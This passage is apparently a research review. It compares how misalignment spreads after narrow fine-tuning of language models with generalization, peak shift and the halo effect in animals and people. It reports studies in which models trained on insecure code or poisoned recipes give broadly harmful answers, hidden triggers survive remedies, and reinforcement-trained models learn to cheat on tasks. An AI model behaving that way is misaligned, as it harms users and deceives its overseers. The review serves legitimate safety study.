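The study establishes a dependable trend across groups of prompts, but the correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the harm scores within groups of up to 20, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the layer with the best result for each model, although many other layers showed the same trend. GPT-5.4's harm scores had a correlation of only about 0.60 with a human's scores for 200 of the answers.

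The result can also depend on how distance is measured. When the researchers used straight-line distance instead of the cosine, the result reversed for a Gemma model trained on insecure code, with more harm at greater distances. Prompts in that model differed far more in the overall strength of their activity than in its direction, so straight-line distance mostly measured strength. This could matter because, as the linear example shows, an item with stronger features can receive more spread without being any closer.

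Another difficulty is that some prompts, such as requests for advice, leave more room for a harmful answer than others, such as requests to translate a sentence. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how open-ended each prompt was. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so the decline with distance might simply reflect fewer opportunities to misbehave. They found no strong link of this kind for insecure code, which accounts for four of the 12 combinations and still shows the decline.

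The opportunity to misbehave does matter. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate prompts, without seeing any answers, by how easily they allow a coherent harmful answer. Prompts with higher ratings drew more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. The correlations for the advice datasets therefore probably combine two effects, which Li and colleagues did not separate.

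### Format and wording

If distance in the network's own space controls spread, changing the form of the training data should change the spread even when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues rewrote three datasets to test this. In one, a user asks what kind of music the assistant likes, and the assistant says it is fond of out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the assistant writes one that returns the same sentence. They also turned bad medical advice into code, and insecure code into advice.

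The versions written as code caused less misalignment than the versions written as conversation, with an average drop of 52.5%. The test questions were conversational, so the code versions resembled them less in form. The result fits the earlier finding that models trained on number sequences misbehaved most when a question had the same layout as the training examples. It may also partly explain why insecure code produces less misalignment in open models than bad advice does.

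The effects of small changes to the test questions are evidence against this account. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of the eight questions by adding one or a few random tokens to the end, and sampled 30 answers to each version. The additions barely affect the meaning, yet harm scores varied across versions by roughly 50 to 75 points out of 100. Distance from the training data hardly predicted this variation, with correlations between -0.06 and -0.12 in the three models tested. It did no better with paraphrases, where the correlations ranged from -0.23 to +0.07.

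The variation was partly predictable, however. The researchers used the harm scores for the 822 prompts to find the direction in the original model's activity that best predicted harm. That direction also predicted the effects of added tokens, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, and of paraphrases, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.42. So the direction in which a prompt differs from the training data matters as well as the distance. But finding this direction requires scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it cannot replace distance for predicting harm before fine-tuning. A developer can use distance to compare broad groups of questions, but not to judge whether a particular wording is safe.

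### Task and topic

We might expect a model trained on bad medical advice to give harmful answers mainly to other medical questions. Askin and colleagues tested this by separating the topic of a prompt from its task (what the user asks the model to do). They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), fine-tuned a separate model on harmful answers for each of the 12 combinations, and tested every model on all 12.

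Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring also tended to misbehave when tutoring about finance or sports. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both tell the user directly what to do. The main results come from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and results from smaller Llama and OLMo models support them.

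Topics and tasks in natural language are hard to compare, because three topics might happen to be more alike than four tasks. The researchers therefore built an artificial language in which they could set how similar the topics were and how similar the tasks were. Each prompt is a sequence of hidden steps, which appear as varying strings of tokens. The topic determines which steps can occur and in what order, and the task determines which of them the network should return. For example, the network might return the last step in one version of a task and the first step in the other. The researchers called one version aligned and the other misaligned. They trained a small network from scratch to give the aligned answers, then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers for a single combination of topic and task.

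Similarity of either kind increased the spread, but task similarity increased it more. Neither version of the answers is harmful in any ordinary sense, so the experiment shows that this pattern can arise without a concept of evil. For the same reason, it can't show whether such a concept contributes to the spread in language models.

Across six artificial tasks, misalignment also spread more widely to other topics when the network had been more accurate on the task beforehand. Askin and colleagues suggest that a well-learned task relies on the same computations for every topic, so changing them for one topic changes them for all. In the linear example, this would correspond to a stronger shared feature. Six tasks is a small sample, but this explanation could partly account for why misalignment spreads more in more capable models.

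The researchers also tried to reverse the misalignment with good examples. Good examples from most of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. Similarity between prompts cannot easily explain why harm depended on the task but recovery did not. Askin and colleagues note that their models had already received extensive safety training, which may make recovery easier.

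Similarity between prompts also does not explain what happens when one model learns from another. Askin and colleagues trained a Llama model on mathematics problems to match the outputs of a misaligned teacher. Its rate of misaligned answers to medical and sports prompts rose from about 7% to between 25% and 32%, depending on the training method. Training on general requests instead raised it to between 58% and 72%. In further experiments, the researchers kept the same teacher but changed who had written the answers, and the pattern of spread still followed the teacher. This fits the formula, in which the teacher determines the error that training corrects and K determines how much of that correction reaches other inputs.

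Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked more generally whether a model's activity on a test prompt before fine-tuning contains information about how it will answer that prompt afterwards. They fitted a statistical model to predict the scores of the later answers from this activity. On held-out prompts, it explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores. The method doesn't depend on distance from the training data, so some of the explained variation may reflect how open-ended or sensitive a question is.

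A second measurement by Zhang and colleagues is closer to the formula. They recorded how fine-tuning shifted the model's activity on training prompts and on test prompts. The more a test prompt's activity before fine-tuning overlapped with that of the training prompts, the more similar their shifts were. In a middle layer, this overlap accounted for up to 84% of the variation in similarity, while overlap with random directions accounted for almost none. In the last layer, overlap with the training prompts accounted for only 26%. All these measurements come from two closely related Qwen models.

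### Longer training

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, examined how spread develops during training. They fine-tuned 12 open models, ranging from 4 to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and separately on secure code. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, and counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. This comparison removes any harm that comes from fine-tuning on code regardless of its content. That is a useful precaution because Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even after training on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum.

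Schreiber and Goldstein gave each of the 12 models two training runs. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both runs. Three others became misaligned in only one. Misalignment also appeared late. At the last checkpoint before it became significant, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task, with a range of 75% to 100% across seven runs.

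The finding about size may not hold generally. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship between size and how much a model changed, among eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. A model with 14 billion weights changed most, and one with 27 billion hardly changed. The largest had 70 billion, so the results don't rule out a threshold near 200 billion. The results are consistent with insecure code being a weak trigger in smaller models. After training on it, the models on average gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, though they became more discriminatory on a longer test.

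The timing of misalignment depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned after learning, on average, only 39% of the task. Stopping training early enough to avoid this left much of the task unlearned. Reckless medical advice is more similar to questions about harm and safety than insecure code is, so the difference is consistent with a gradient in which more similar behaviour changes sooner and more. But the researchers judged this similarity themselves rather than measuring it in the networks.

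Late misalignment seems to conflict with the linear example, in which B rises in step with A from the beginning. The delay could arise because K changes during training, as Reddy and colleagues' results suggest, or because success at the task levels off while the underlying preference keeps growing. To illustrate the second explanation, suppose a network starts with a 5% chance of writing insecure code and a 0.25% chance of giving a harmful answer to some unrelated question. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), these are about -3 and -6. Suppose also that the harmful answer always moves half as far as the insecure code on this scale. When insecure code reaches +3, or 95%, the harmful answer is at -3, or 5%. If training pushes insecure code on to +9, which is almost 100%, the harmful answer reaches 0, or 50%. Most of the increase in harmful answers then comes after the task looks finished,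 even though the ratio between the two movements never changes. The second stage would need much more training than the first, though, because the error shrinks as the network gets better at the task.

Misalignment may also seem to emerge late partly because of how it is measured. A small rise can go undetected until it becomes statistically significant, while progress on the coding task is easy to measure. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, misalignment began to appear while coding skill was still improving.

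Longer training made the pigeons' gradients steeper, and Peterson and Griffiths note that people generalize more narrowly as they see more examples. Networks trained on insecure code, by contrast, began to misbehave on remote questions only after they had seen many examples. The measurements are not quite comparable, and the results may be compatible, because a steeper gradient can still be higher everywhere. A remote response can therefore grow even as it shrinks relative to responses closer to the training task. To find out whether this happened, researchers would need to measure the whole gradient at several points during fine-tuning, and Schreiber and Goldstein measured only the average over their test. The practical difference for developers remains that more training on a narrow task did not protect these networks against wider harm.

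### The shape of the decline

The evidence supports the claim that values spread less as distance increases in the network's own space, but it does not show that this space matches human judgments of similarity. None of these studies asked people to rate how similar the training and test prompts were, and some results suggest that such ratings would differ from distances in the network's space. A person would probably see the two versions of the recorder answer as expressing the same taste and would hardly notice a stray token at the end of a question, but networks responded strongly to both changes.

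The evidence also does not show that the decline is exponential, as in Shepard's law, which *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) extends to more natural material in people. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so it would be the same for a straight line, an exponential curve or a sudden drop followed by a slow decline. The linear example implies a straight line when two items have features of equal overall strength, because the spread between them then equals their cosine, and Li and colleagues' distance is 1 minus the cosine. Spread would then fall by equal amounts, rather than equal proportions, for equal steps of distance, though real networks may follow neither pattern.

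Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, looked for Shepard's pattern in an image network trained to recognize 15 kinds of animal. They plotted how strongly the network assigned each picture to its category against the picture's distance from the category's centre. When they used the ordinary average as the centre, the response rose with distance for some pictures and fell for others. They then searched for a different centre that would make the response fall steadily, and found one. Choosing the centre this way biases the result toward a steady fall, and a steady fall need not be exponential. The experiment also measured only how the network recognized animals it had been trained on, so it doesn't show how training on one thing changes the response to another.

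## How training on contrasts narrows or moves the spread

Training on more insecure code did not confine the misconduct to code. Training on contrasts is another way to limit spread. In discrimination training, an experimenter rewards a response to one stimulus but not to another, so the learner also learns when the response brings no reward.

### Tones and silence

Jenkins and Harrison (1960) trained pigeons to peck a lit key for food while a 1,000-hertz tone played. For some birds, the tone played throughout training. In later tests with tones from 300 to 3,500 hertz, these birds pecked at about the same rate at every pitch, so their gradients were nearly flat. For other birds, the tone came and went during training, and pecking brought food only while it played. These birds pecked fastest at 1,000 hertz and more slowly at higher and lower pitches, although they had heard no other pitch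 in training.

The other birds responded to pitch, so deafness to it can't explain the flat gradients. A likelier explanation is that a constant tone carries no information about food. The chamber, the lit key and the tone all accompany food equally often, so the response can attach to any of them. Suppose a network adds up weighted features, as in the earlier linear example, and the constant features of the chamber are three times as strong as those of a particular tone. If the network learns only that the chamber and tone together mean food, the chamber accounts for 0.9 of the response and the tone for 0.1, so a completely different tone still draws a response of 0.9. If the network also learns that the chamber in silence means no food, the chamber's share falls to zero and the tone's rises to 1, so a completely different tone draws no response.

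Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade argued in 1946 that pitch or colour does not affect an animal's behaviour until the animal has met contrasts along that dimension. Guttman and Kalish's pigeons do not fit this view easily, because they produced steep gradients after training with a single colour. The colour was on the key they were pecking, which may have made it more noticeable than a background tone, and the birds may also have learned earlier in life that colour matters. A contrast can therefore produce a gradient, but it may not be the only way to do so.

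Fine-tuning a model on only insecure code resembles training pigeons with a tone that never stops. In every example the assistant is replying to a user, the topic is code and the reply is harmful, so the set contains no evidence of whether the harm is specific to code or applies to replies in general. Unlike the pigeons, the model has had a great deal of earlier training in which its replies were harmless, but fine-tuning does not repeat that training.

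### Peak shift

Training on a contrast can also move the strongest response past the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one, an effect called peak shift. Hanson (1957, 1959) rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres but not at one of 560. The birds then strongly preferred 540 to 550, although they had never earned food at 540 (Livesey and McLaren, 2009, *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*). Pecking fell sharply at 530 and below.

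Kenneth Spence had published an explanation in 1937, before anyone had observed the effect in this form. In his account, reward builds up a tendency to respond (excitation) that spreads around the rewarded stimulus, and non-reward builds up a tendency to hold back (inhibition) that spreads around the unrewarded one. The animal's response is the difference between the two. Put the rewarded stimulus at x = 0 and the unrewarded one at x = 1, and let inhibition be half as strong as excitation:

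response(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5 × exp(−(x − 1)²/2).

At the rewarded stimulus, the response is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. At x = −0.3, excitation has dropped slightly, to 0.96, but inhibition has dropped more, to 0.21, which leaves a response of 0.74. The curve peaks near this point. Farther out, excitation also weakens, and the response falls to 0.54 at −1 and 0.13 at −2. At the unrewarded stimulus, on the other side, the response is only 0.11.

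The shift depends on the shape of the gradients. The curves above are Gaussian, with rounded tops, so excitation barely falls a short distance from zero. If both gradients are exponential, as in Shepard's law, they have sharp peaks, and exp(−|x|) − 0.5 × exp(−|x − 1|) is highest exactly at the rewarded stimulus. Peak shift is therefore some evidence against a strictly exponential gradient, at least close to the trained item. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed the animal data in *A century of generalization* and concluded that Gaussian curves describe most gradients better than exponential ones, except along dimensions of intensity. Shepard could reply that confusion between neighbouring stimuli rounds off the top of an exponential gradient.

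The height of the peak is a more serious problem for Spence's account. Subtracting inhibition can only lower the curve, so the new peak should be lower than that of a bird that never met the unrewarded light. But Hanson's pigeons pecked faster at 540 than birds trained only on 550 pecked at any wavelength. Psychologists usually attribute this to a separate effect, behavioural contrast, in which a response grows stronger when the alternative gets worse. Spence's account is better at predicting when the peak will not move. If unrewarded stimuli lie at equal distances on both sides of the rewarded one, their effects on the peak's position cancel out, and adding a matching curve at x = −1 to the formula returns the peak to zero. *When time matters*, a study of conditioning with stimuli on both sides, found no shift and cites an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which people trained this way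 also showed none.

People only sometimes behave like the pigeons. In most human experiments with a simple dimension such as brightness, accuracy keeps rising towards the extremes, because people who have worked out that "brighter means left" can apply the rule most confidently to the brightest items. Livesey and McLaren tried to prevent this by training 32 students on two very similar greens, showing unrelated patterns in between so that the students couldn't compare the greens directly. Early in the test, the students were most accurate on hues somewhat beyond the trained ones. As they saw more of the range, this peak disappeared and accuracy kept rising towards the extremes. A follow-up experiment linked the early peak to an inability to describe how the two greens differed.

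However, a verbal rule can't fully explain gradients without a peak, because pigeons produce them too. Spetch and Cheng (1998), in *A STEP-FUNCTION IN PIGEONS TEMPORAL GENERALIZATION IN THE PEAK SHIFT TASK*, rewarded pigeons for pecking after a signal of one duration and not another, and the birds' responses to other durations followed a step function. The shape of the gradient seems to depend on the kind of dimension as well as the kind of learner.

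Small artificial networks also show peak shift. In *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) trained networks on the same tasks experimenters had given to animals, and they generalized as the animals had. Such a network can produce peak shift without separate gradients of excitation and inhibition. The rewarded and unrewarded stimuli activate many of the same units, and training reduces the influence of the units that respond mainly to the unrewarded one. A new stimulus on the far side of the rewarded one activates fewer of those units, so it can draw a stronger response than the rewarded stimulus does.

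Peak shift also depends on how the learner acquires the contrast. Herbert Terrace reported in 1964 that pigeons showed no peak shift when they had learned a contrast with hardly any mistakes. *How training and testing histories affect generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2007) reproduced this effect of errorless learning with a simple network. The formula for a single training step suggests that this happens because a learner that never responds to the unrewarded stimulus makes no error there, so little inhibition builds up.

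### Things that share an outcome

Sharing an outcome can also increase spread between two things that otherwise have little in common. In this effect, called acquired equivalence, later learning about one carries over to the other. Honey and Hall (1989) gave rats food after two different sounds and nothing after a third. They then paired one of the food sounds with a shock. The rats became more afraid of the other food sound than of the sound without food, although the shock had followed neither.

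Perhaps each food sound made the rats expect food, and the fear became associated with that expectation. Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers proposed a different mechanism in 1993, in a network model of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Their network passes its inputs through a narrow hidden layer while learning to predict outcomes. Because the layer has little room, training makes the representations of cues more similar when they predict the same thing and less similar when they predict different things.

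The effect appears even in a very small network with one input for each sound (A, B and C), a single hidden unit and an output for food. All the weights start close to zero, and training pairs A and B with food and C with nothing. The output for a sound is the weight from that sound to the hidden unit multiplied by the weight from the hidden unit to food. Training ends when this product is 1 for A and B, with weights of about 0.84 from A and B to the hidden unit and 1.19 from the hidden unit to food. The weight from C stays near zero. The network then gets an output for shock and is trained on A alone until that output is 1. If only the new output weight can change, B's shock response also reaches 1. If the weight from A can change too, B's response reaches about 0.71, while C's stays near zero. Without the hidden unit, A and B would have no weight in common, so training on A could not change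 the response to B.

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out the mathematics for larger networks of this kind in 2019. Their networks are linear, with a hidden layer but no other complications, and they learn a dataset as a set of separate patterns. Each pattern has a strength s, which reflects how much of the data it accounts for. In the simplest case, the amount a that the network has learned of a pattern grows at the rate

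da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ,

where τ sets the overall speed of learning. Growth is slow while a is near zero, then rapid, and it stops when a reaches s. Strong patterns take off first. The difference between plants and animals accounts for more of the data than the difference between two kinds of bird, so the network learns the broad distinction before the fine one.

Training rearranges representations in nonlinear networks. In *Categorical Perception* (2020), a network with two hidden layers learned to recognize handwritten digits. Before training, its internal activity hardly separated 4s from 9s. After training, it separated them clearly, and along a series of images that changed gradually from a 4 into a 9, the activity differed most between neighbouring images at the boundary between the two digits.

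Nobody designed these models to explain how a chatbot's conduct changes, and they are more a part of the idea's history than evidence about language models. But they show that training can create the similarity along which values later spread. This would fit Reddy and colleagues' finding that the match between insecure code and harmful answers mostly appeared during fine-tuning.

### Narrow and general solutions

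If broad patterns are easier to learn than fine ones, a language model trained on one kind of misconduct might become generally bad because that is the easier change. Soligo and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* by looking for a model that gives harmful medical advice but doesn't misbehave on other topics.

The obvious contrast is to mix in good advice about other topics, but it didn't work. The models either became generally misaligned or, when good advice made up enough of the mixture to prevent that, learned little of the bad medical advice. The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss:

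total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on questions outside medicine have moved from those of the original model. The number λ sets how heavily training penalises this movement. With a large enough λ, a model gave bad advice in up to 65% of its answers to medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A network can therefore learn only the narrow behaviour, but ordinary fine-tuning produces the general one.

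To find out why, the researchers compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions. They measured efficiency by scaling each set of weight changes up or down and recording the loss on the training examples at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change. They measured stability by adding random noise to the weight changes, and the loss rose faster for the narrow solution. When they removed the penalty and continued training a narrow model on the same medical examples, it went back to being generally misaligned. The general solution also had more effect on the model's predictions for text like its pretraining data, which suggests that it draws on a distinction the model was already using heavily.

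One possible reason that a generally bad model is also better at giving bad medical advice is that a narrow model has to recognize medical questions, and a few mistakes raise its loss sharply. The loss for an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a generally bad model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.9 on every medical question, for a loss of 0.105. A narrow model does the same on 95% of the questions, but fails to recognize the other 5% as medical and gives the harmful answer a probability of only 0.001. Its average loss is then 0.445, about four times as high. Because the training set contains only medical questions, checking the topic does nothing to lower the loss.

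This may be why the networks don't follow the size principle, which would have favoured the narrow hypothesis. A network needs an extra condition to express that hypothesis, which makes it more complex than the broad one.

In a talk about *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo acknowledged that the paper's measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that the team had not tested whether they predict how models generalize. The comparison of losses is also slightly unfair to the narrow solution, because only that solution was trained with a penalty. The model's return to general misalignment after the penalty was removed is more convincing, since both solutions were then available.

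### Conditional misalignment

Developers don't commonly use a penalty of this kind. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three remedies that developers do use: mixing bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds to the training examples an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour. All three removed most or all of the misalignment on standard test questions, but could leave misalignment that appeared only when a question resembled the training data in some way.

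One experiment was close to the pigeon procedure. The researchers generated recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were harmless, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of the two. They tested the models on the usual open-ended questions and on versions of them that mentioned fish or the sea. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave them to 8.7% of prompts from a user who was bored on a fishing trip and to 4.3% of questions about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. These rates are low, and they come from questions the researchers selected.

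The effect was larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in every mixture. When the researchers added an instruction to write each answer as a Python string, a piece of text inside a program, the rate rose to 22.3% for the model trained with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained with 90%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 31.2% and 43.3%. These rates are averages, and on certain questions misalignment was highest at an intermediate mixture and fell as the share of insecure code grew.

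Mixing good examples into the training data seems to make the gradient steeper. After training on insecure code alone, GPT-4o gives misaligned answers to about 20% of ordinary questions and 65% of questions that evoke coding. When one in ten examples is good, the rates are below 0.4% and about 25%. The comparison is rough because the coding prompts in the two experiments may not match exactly, but both rates fell, and the rate for ordinary questions fell proportionally much more. Jenkins and Harrison's birds showed a similar steepening once silence went unrewarded.

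Training on good examples afterwards was more thorough. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o's rate under the coding instruction was 0.41%, about ten times its rate without the instruction but still very low. A 1979 finding by Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles is a closer parallel here than discrimination training. Rats that had learned to fear a signal in one chamber, and then lost the fear in another, showed it again when they returned to the first. The later training had taught them that the signal was safe in the second chamber.

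The results also change the interpretation of an earlier control. Betley and colleagues had found almost no misalignment in models trained on examples where users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. When Dubiński and colleagues framed the test questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on those examples gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

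When the context triggers it, the misconduct is as varied as in ordinary emergent misalignment. If someone mentions the sea, a model trained on poisonous fish recipes gives harmful answers about money and boredom as well as fish. The model learned to separate contexts because its training data contrasted fish with other food, but nothing in the data distinguished poisoning people from other kinds of harm, and the model did not learn that distinction. To narrow the conduct itself, a developer would presumably need to include good answers to other questions about fish in the training data, though Dubiński and colleagues did not test this.

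Dubiński and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the effect of fine-tuning into a general shift in behaviour and a set of tendencies tied to features of the training context. The remedies reduce the general shift but leave some of the tied tendencies in place. Their experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, which they call a toy setting, but they cite a more realistic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. Those researchers trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well, and the models learned to cheat on their tasks. Safety training on conversations then removed the resulting misalignment from conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks on its own.

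The comparison with animals holds up well here, because in both cases a contrast changes where a response appears but may leave it available elsewhere. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding good examples can even strengthen a hidden trigger, because the clean data contrasts with the bad data. A low rate of misalignment on general questions is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave in contexts that resemble its worst training data. The remedies are still worth using, since they usually lower the rate in those contexts too.

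### Whether values shift past the trained example

Conditional misalignment shows that contrasts can narrow spread in language models, but not that they can move it. There appears to be no published test of peak shift in a language model's conduct, and the small networks of the 1990s and 2000s, which responded to stimuli such as lights and tones, are very different from language models.

A test would need a behaviour that comes in degrees. Researchers could write financial advice at ten levels of risk, train a model to give advice at level 4 and avoid level 5, and then measure how likely it is to give advice at each level. Spence's account implies that this likelihood would peak slightly below level 4 and be low at level 1. A model that behaved like a person who has found the rule "less risk is better" would instead favour level 1 most. On Spence's account, also training the model to avoid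 level 3 should remove the shift, and the simple rule would no longer fit the training.

The outcome would matter in practice because developers often train models on this kind of contrast, using pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. If the worse answers are nearly always the riskier ones, the trained model might become more cautious than any answer its developers chose. Language models can put many rules into words, so the human experiments give some reason to expect movement all the way to the extreme. But those experiments tested colours and brightness, and we can only guess whether their results apply to a model's values.

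## The halo effect in human judgment

Generalization gradients, peak shift and acquired equivalence all describe how responses spread from one stimulus to another. In the halo effect, a judgment about one quality of a person influences judgments about their other qualities, even when those qualities have little in common. For example, an officer who thinks a cadet is intelligent may also overrate the cadet's physique.

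The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, although Saal (1980) traces the observation to Wells in 1909 and Webb in 1915. Thorndike had noticed it in companies' ratings of their employees. He then looked at ratings from the US Army, which asked officers to mark their men separately for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, repeats his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's marks for intelligence correlated at 0.64 with those for character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique.

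Thorndike thought such correlations were too high and too even. A cadet's intelligence is only weakly related to his physique, so a correlation of 0.51 is hard to believe, especially since random errors in the ratings would pull it towards zero. Intelligence should also be much more closely related to leadership than to physique, yet the two correlations differ by only 0.07. Thorndike concluded that officers could not consider each quality separately, and that their feeling about the man as a whole influenced every rating.

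### True and illusory halo

High correlations alone do not prove that conclusion, because good qualities may actually occur together. In 1981, the psychologist William Cooper distinguished true halo, the correlation between ratings that reflects a real correlation between the traits, from illusory halo, the correlation that raters add.

A small calculation shows how they combine. Suppose that two traits each have a variance of 1 among the cadets and a correlation of 0.2. An officer perceives both traits accurately but adds his general impression of each cadet, in the same amount, to both marks. The impression has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to either trait. The covariance of the marks is then 0.2 from the traits plus 0.5 from the shared impression, and each mark has a variance of 1 + 0.5:

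correlation between marks = (0.2 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.47.

The true halo is 0.2, and the officer has added the other 0.27. The same impression would raise a true correlation of 0 to 0.33, and one of 0.5 to 0.67. A shared impression therefore raises all three correlations and shrinks the gap between the highest and the lowest from 0.5 to 0.33, which are the two signs that made Thorndike suspicious.

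However, the size of the halo effect can't be calculated from the correlation between marks alone. Marks would also have a correlation of 0.47 if the traits themselves did and the officer added nothing, or if the traits were unrelated and the impression had a variance of 0.88. To tell which is true, a researcher needs to know the real correlation between the traits, and for qualities such as leadership or character, the available measures usually all rely on somebody's judgment.

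Even with a good measure of the real correlation, a halo can be missed. Several studies that compared ratings with such a measure found "negative halo", in which the ratings correlated less than the traits did. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* argues that raters can add a halo and still produce this result if they also judge inaccurately, and supports this by reanalysing data from two of these studies. If the officer's marks in the example also contain random errors with a variance of 3, the correlation between them drops to 0.7/4.5, or 0.16. This is below the true 0.2, even though his general impression affects every mark as strongly as before.

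The example also assumes that the impression has nothing to do with the cadet's real qualities. A general impression usually has some basis, and when it does, it can make a specific judgment more accurate. An officer who has hardly seen a cadet lead, but has good reason to think well of him, may rate his leadership more accurately by letting that opinion guide the mark. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a study of selection interviews, makes this point and also describes a case in which the impression misled. Raters who saw photographs of university students expected the attractive ones to do better academically, but attractiveness did not correlate with actual performance.

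Murphy, Jako and Anhalt reviewed this research in 1993 and rejected most of the traditional view, including the assumptions that halo error is common and always harmful. They proposed that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as outcomes, because these measures do not separate true halo from illusory halo. Thorndike's idea remains a hypothesis, but their criticism removes most of the support that correlations between ratings had seemed to give it.

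### A warm and a cold instructor

An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing the general impression a person makes while keeping their other qualities the same. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, did this with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong French accent. They filmed two interviews of about seven minutes each, in which he answered the same questions. In one he was warm, and said he enjoyed class discussion and set papers that students seemed to like. In the other he said he allowed little discussion and gave weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading.

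The researchers showed one of the two films to each of 118 students at the University of Michigan. The students rated how much they expected to like the instructor on an 8-point scale, averaging 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. They also rated his looks, mannerisms and accent from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating". Most of the warm group found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most of the cold group found them irritating. The warm group was evenly divided on his accent, and the cold group's opinion of it was overwhelmingly negative.

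The man and his accent were supposed to be the same in both films, but he might have smiled more in the warm one. Nisbett and Wilson therefore showed the films without sound to another 34 students. These students rated his looks and mannerisms only trivially higher in the warm film, which suggests that the original difference came mainly from what he said. With so few students, the check could have missed a modest difference, and a silent film cannot show whether he spoke more harshly when acting cold.

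Earlier experiments had mostly shown a weaker form of the halo effect, in which people lack the information to judge a trait directly. People who see only a photograph, for example, can do little except guess personality from looks. Nisbett and Wilson's students could see and hear everything they needed to judge, so the researchers concluded that a general impression alters even judgments that people could make independently. The wording of the question leaves some doubt about whether the impression changed what the students perceived, because they rated how they would feel about each characteristic if they took the instructor's course. Someone can hear an accent exactly as others do and still find it more annoying in a person they dislike.

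Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the original students whether liking or disliking the instructor had influenced their ratings of his characteristics. Most said it had not. Another 56 were asked whether his characteristics had influenced how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold version said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. In interviews afterwards, most students stood by their denials, and one insisted, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance".

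The students mostly had the direction of influence backwards. The researchers acknowledge that the accent may have been unattractive in itself. If so, the cold group was partly right, and the warm group was wrong to think the accent had no effect. In either case, raters' own reports are a poor way to detect a halo effect.

### Which judgments move

In the instructor experiment, ratings of all three characteristics shifted in the same direction. Research on physical attractiveness covers many more traits. Eagly and colleagues (1991) combined 76 studies in which people judged the personalities of attractive and unattractive strangers. On average, good looks had a moderate effect, but its size depended heavily on the trait. The effect was largest for social competence, intermediate for intellectual competence, psychological adjustment and potency (traits such as strength and dominance), and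 near zero for integrity and concern for others.

This result matters for the comparison with value spread because integrity and concern for others are the qualities closest to moral values. *Don't Judge a Book by Its Cover, Revisited* directly tested whether the halo effect extends to values. The researchers filmed 118 women reading a weather forecast and had 118 judges rate the women's attractiveness, traits and values. The judges credited attractive women with more desirable traits, but attractiveness did not correlate with the values they attributed to the women.

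A more recent study, described in Neuroscience News' *'Beauty Goggles'*, shows that the attractiveness halo extends well beyond Western countries. Carlota Batres and colleagues recruited more than 11,000 people in 45 countries to rate photographs of 60 men and 60 women. In all 11 world regions, people rated the more attractive faces as more confident, emotionally stable, intelligent, responsible, sociable and trustworthy. Each participant rated only one trait, so their rating of attractiveness couldn't have influenced their rating of intelligence, and the agreement between ratings must come from the faces and what people in many countries infer from them.

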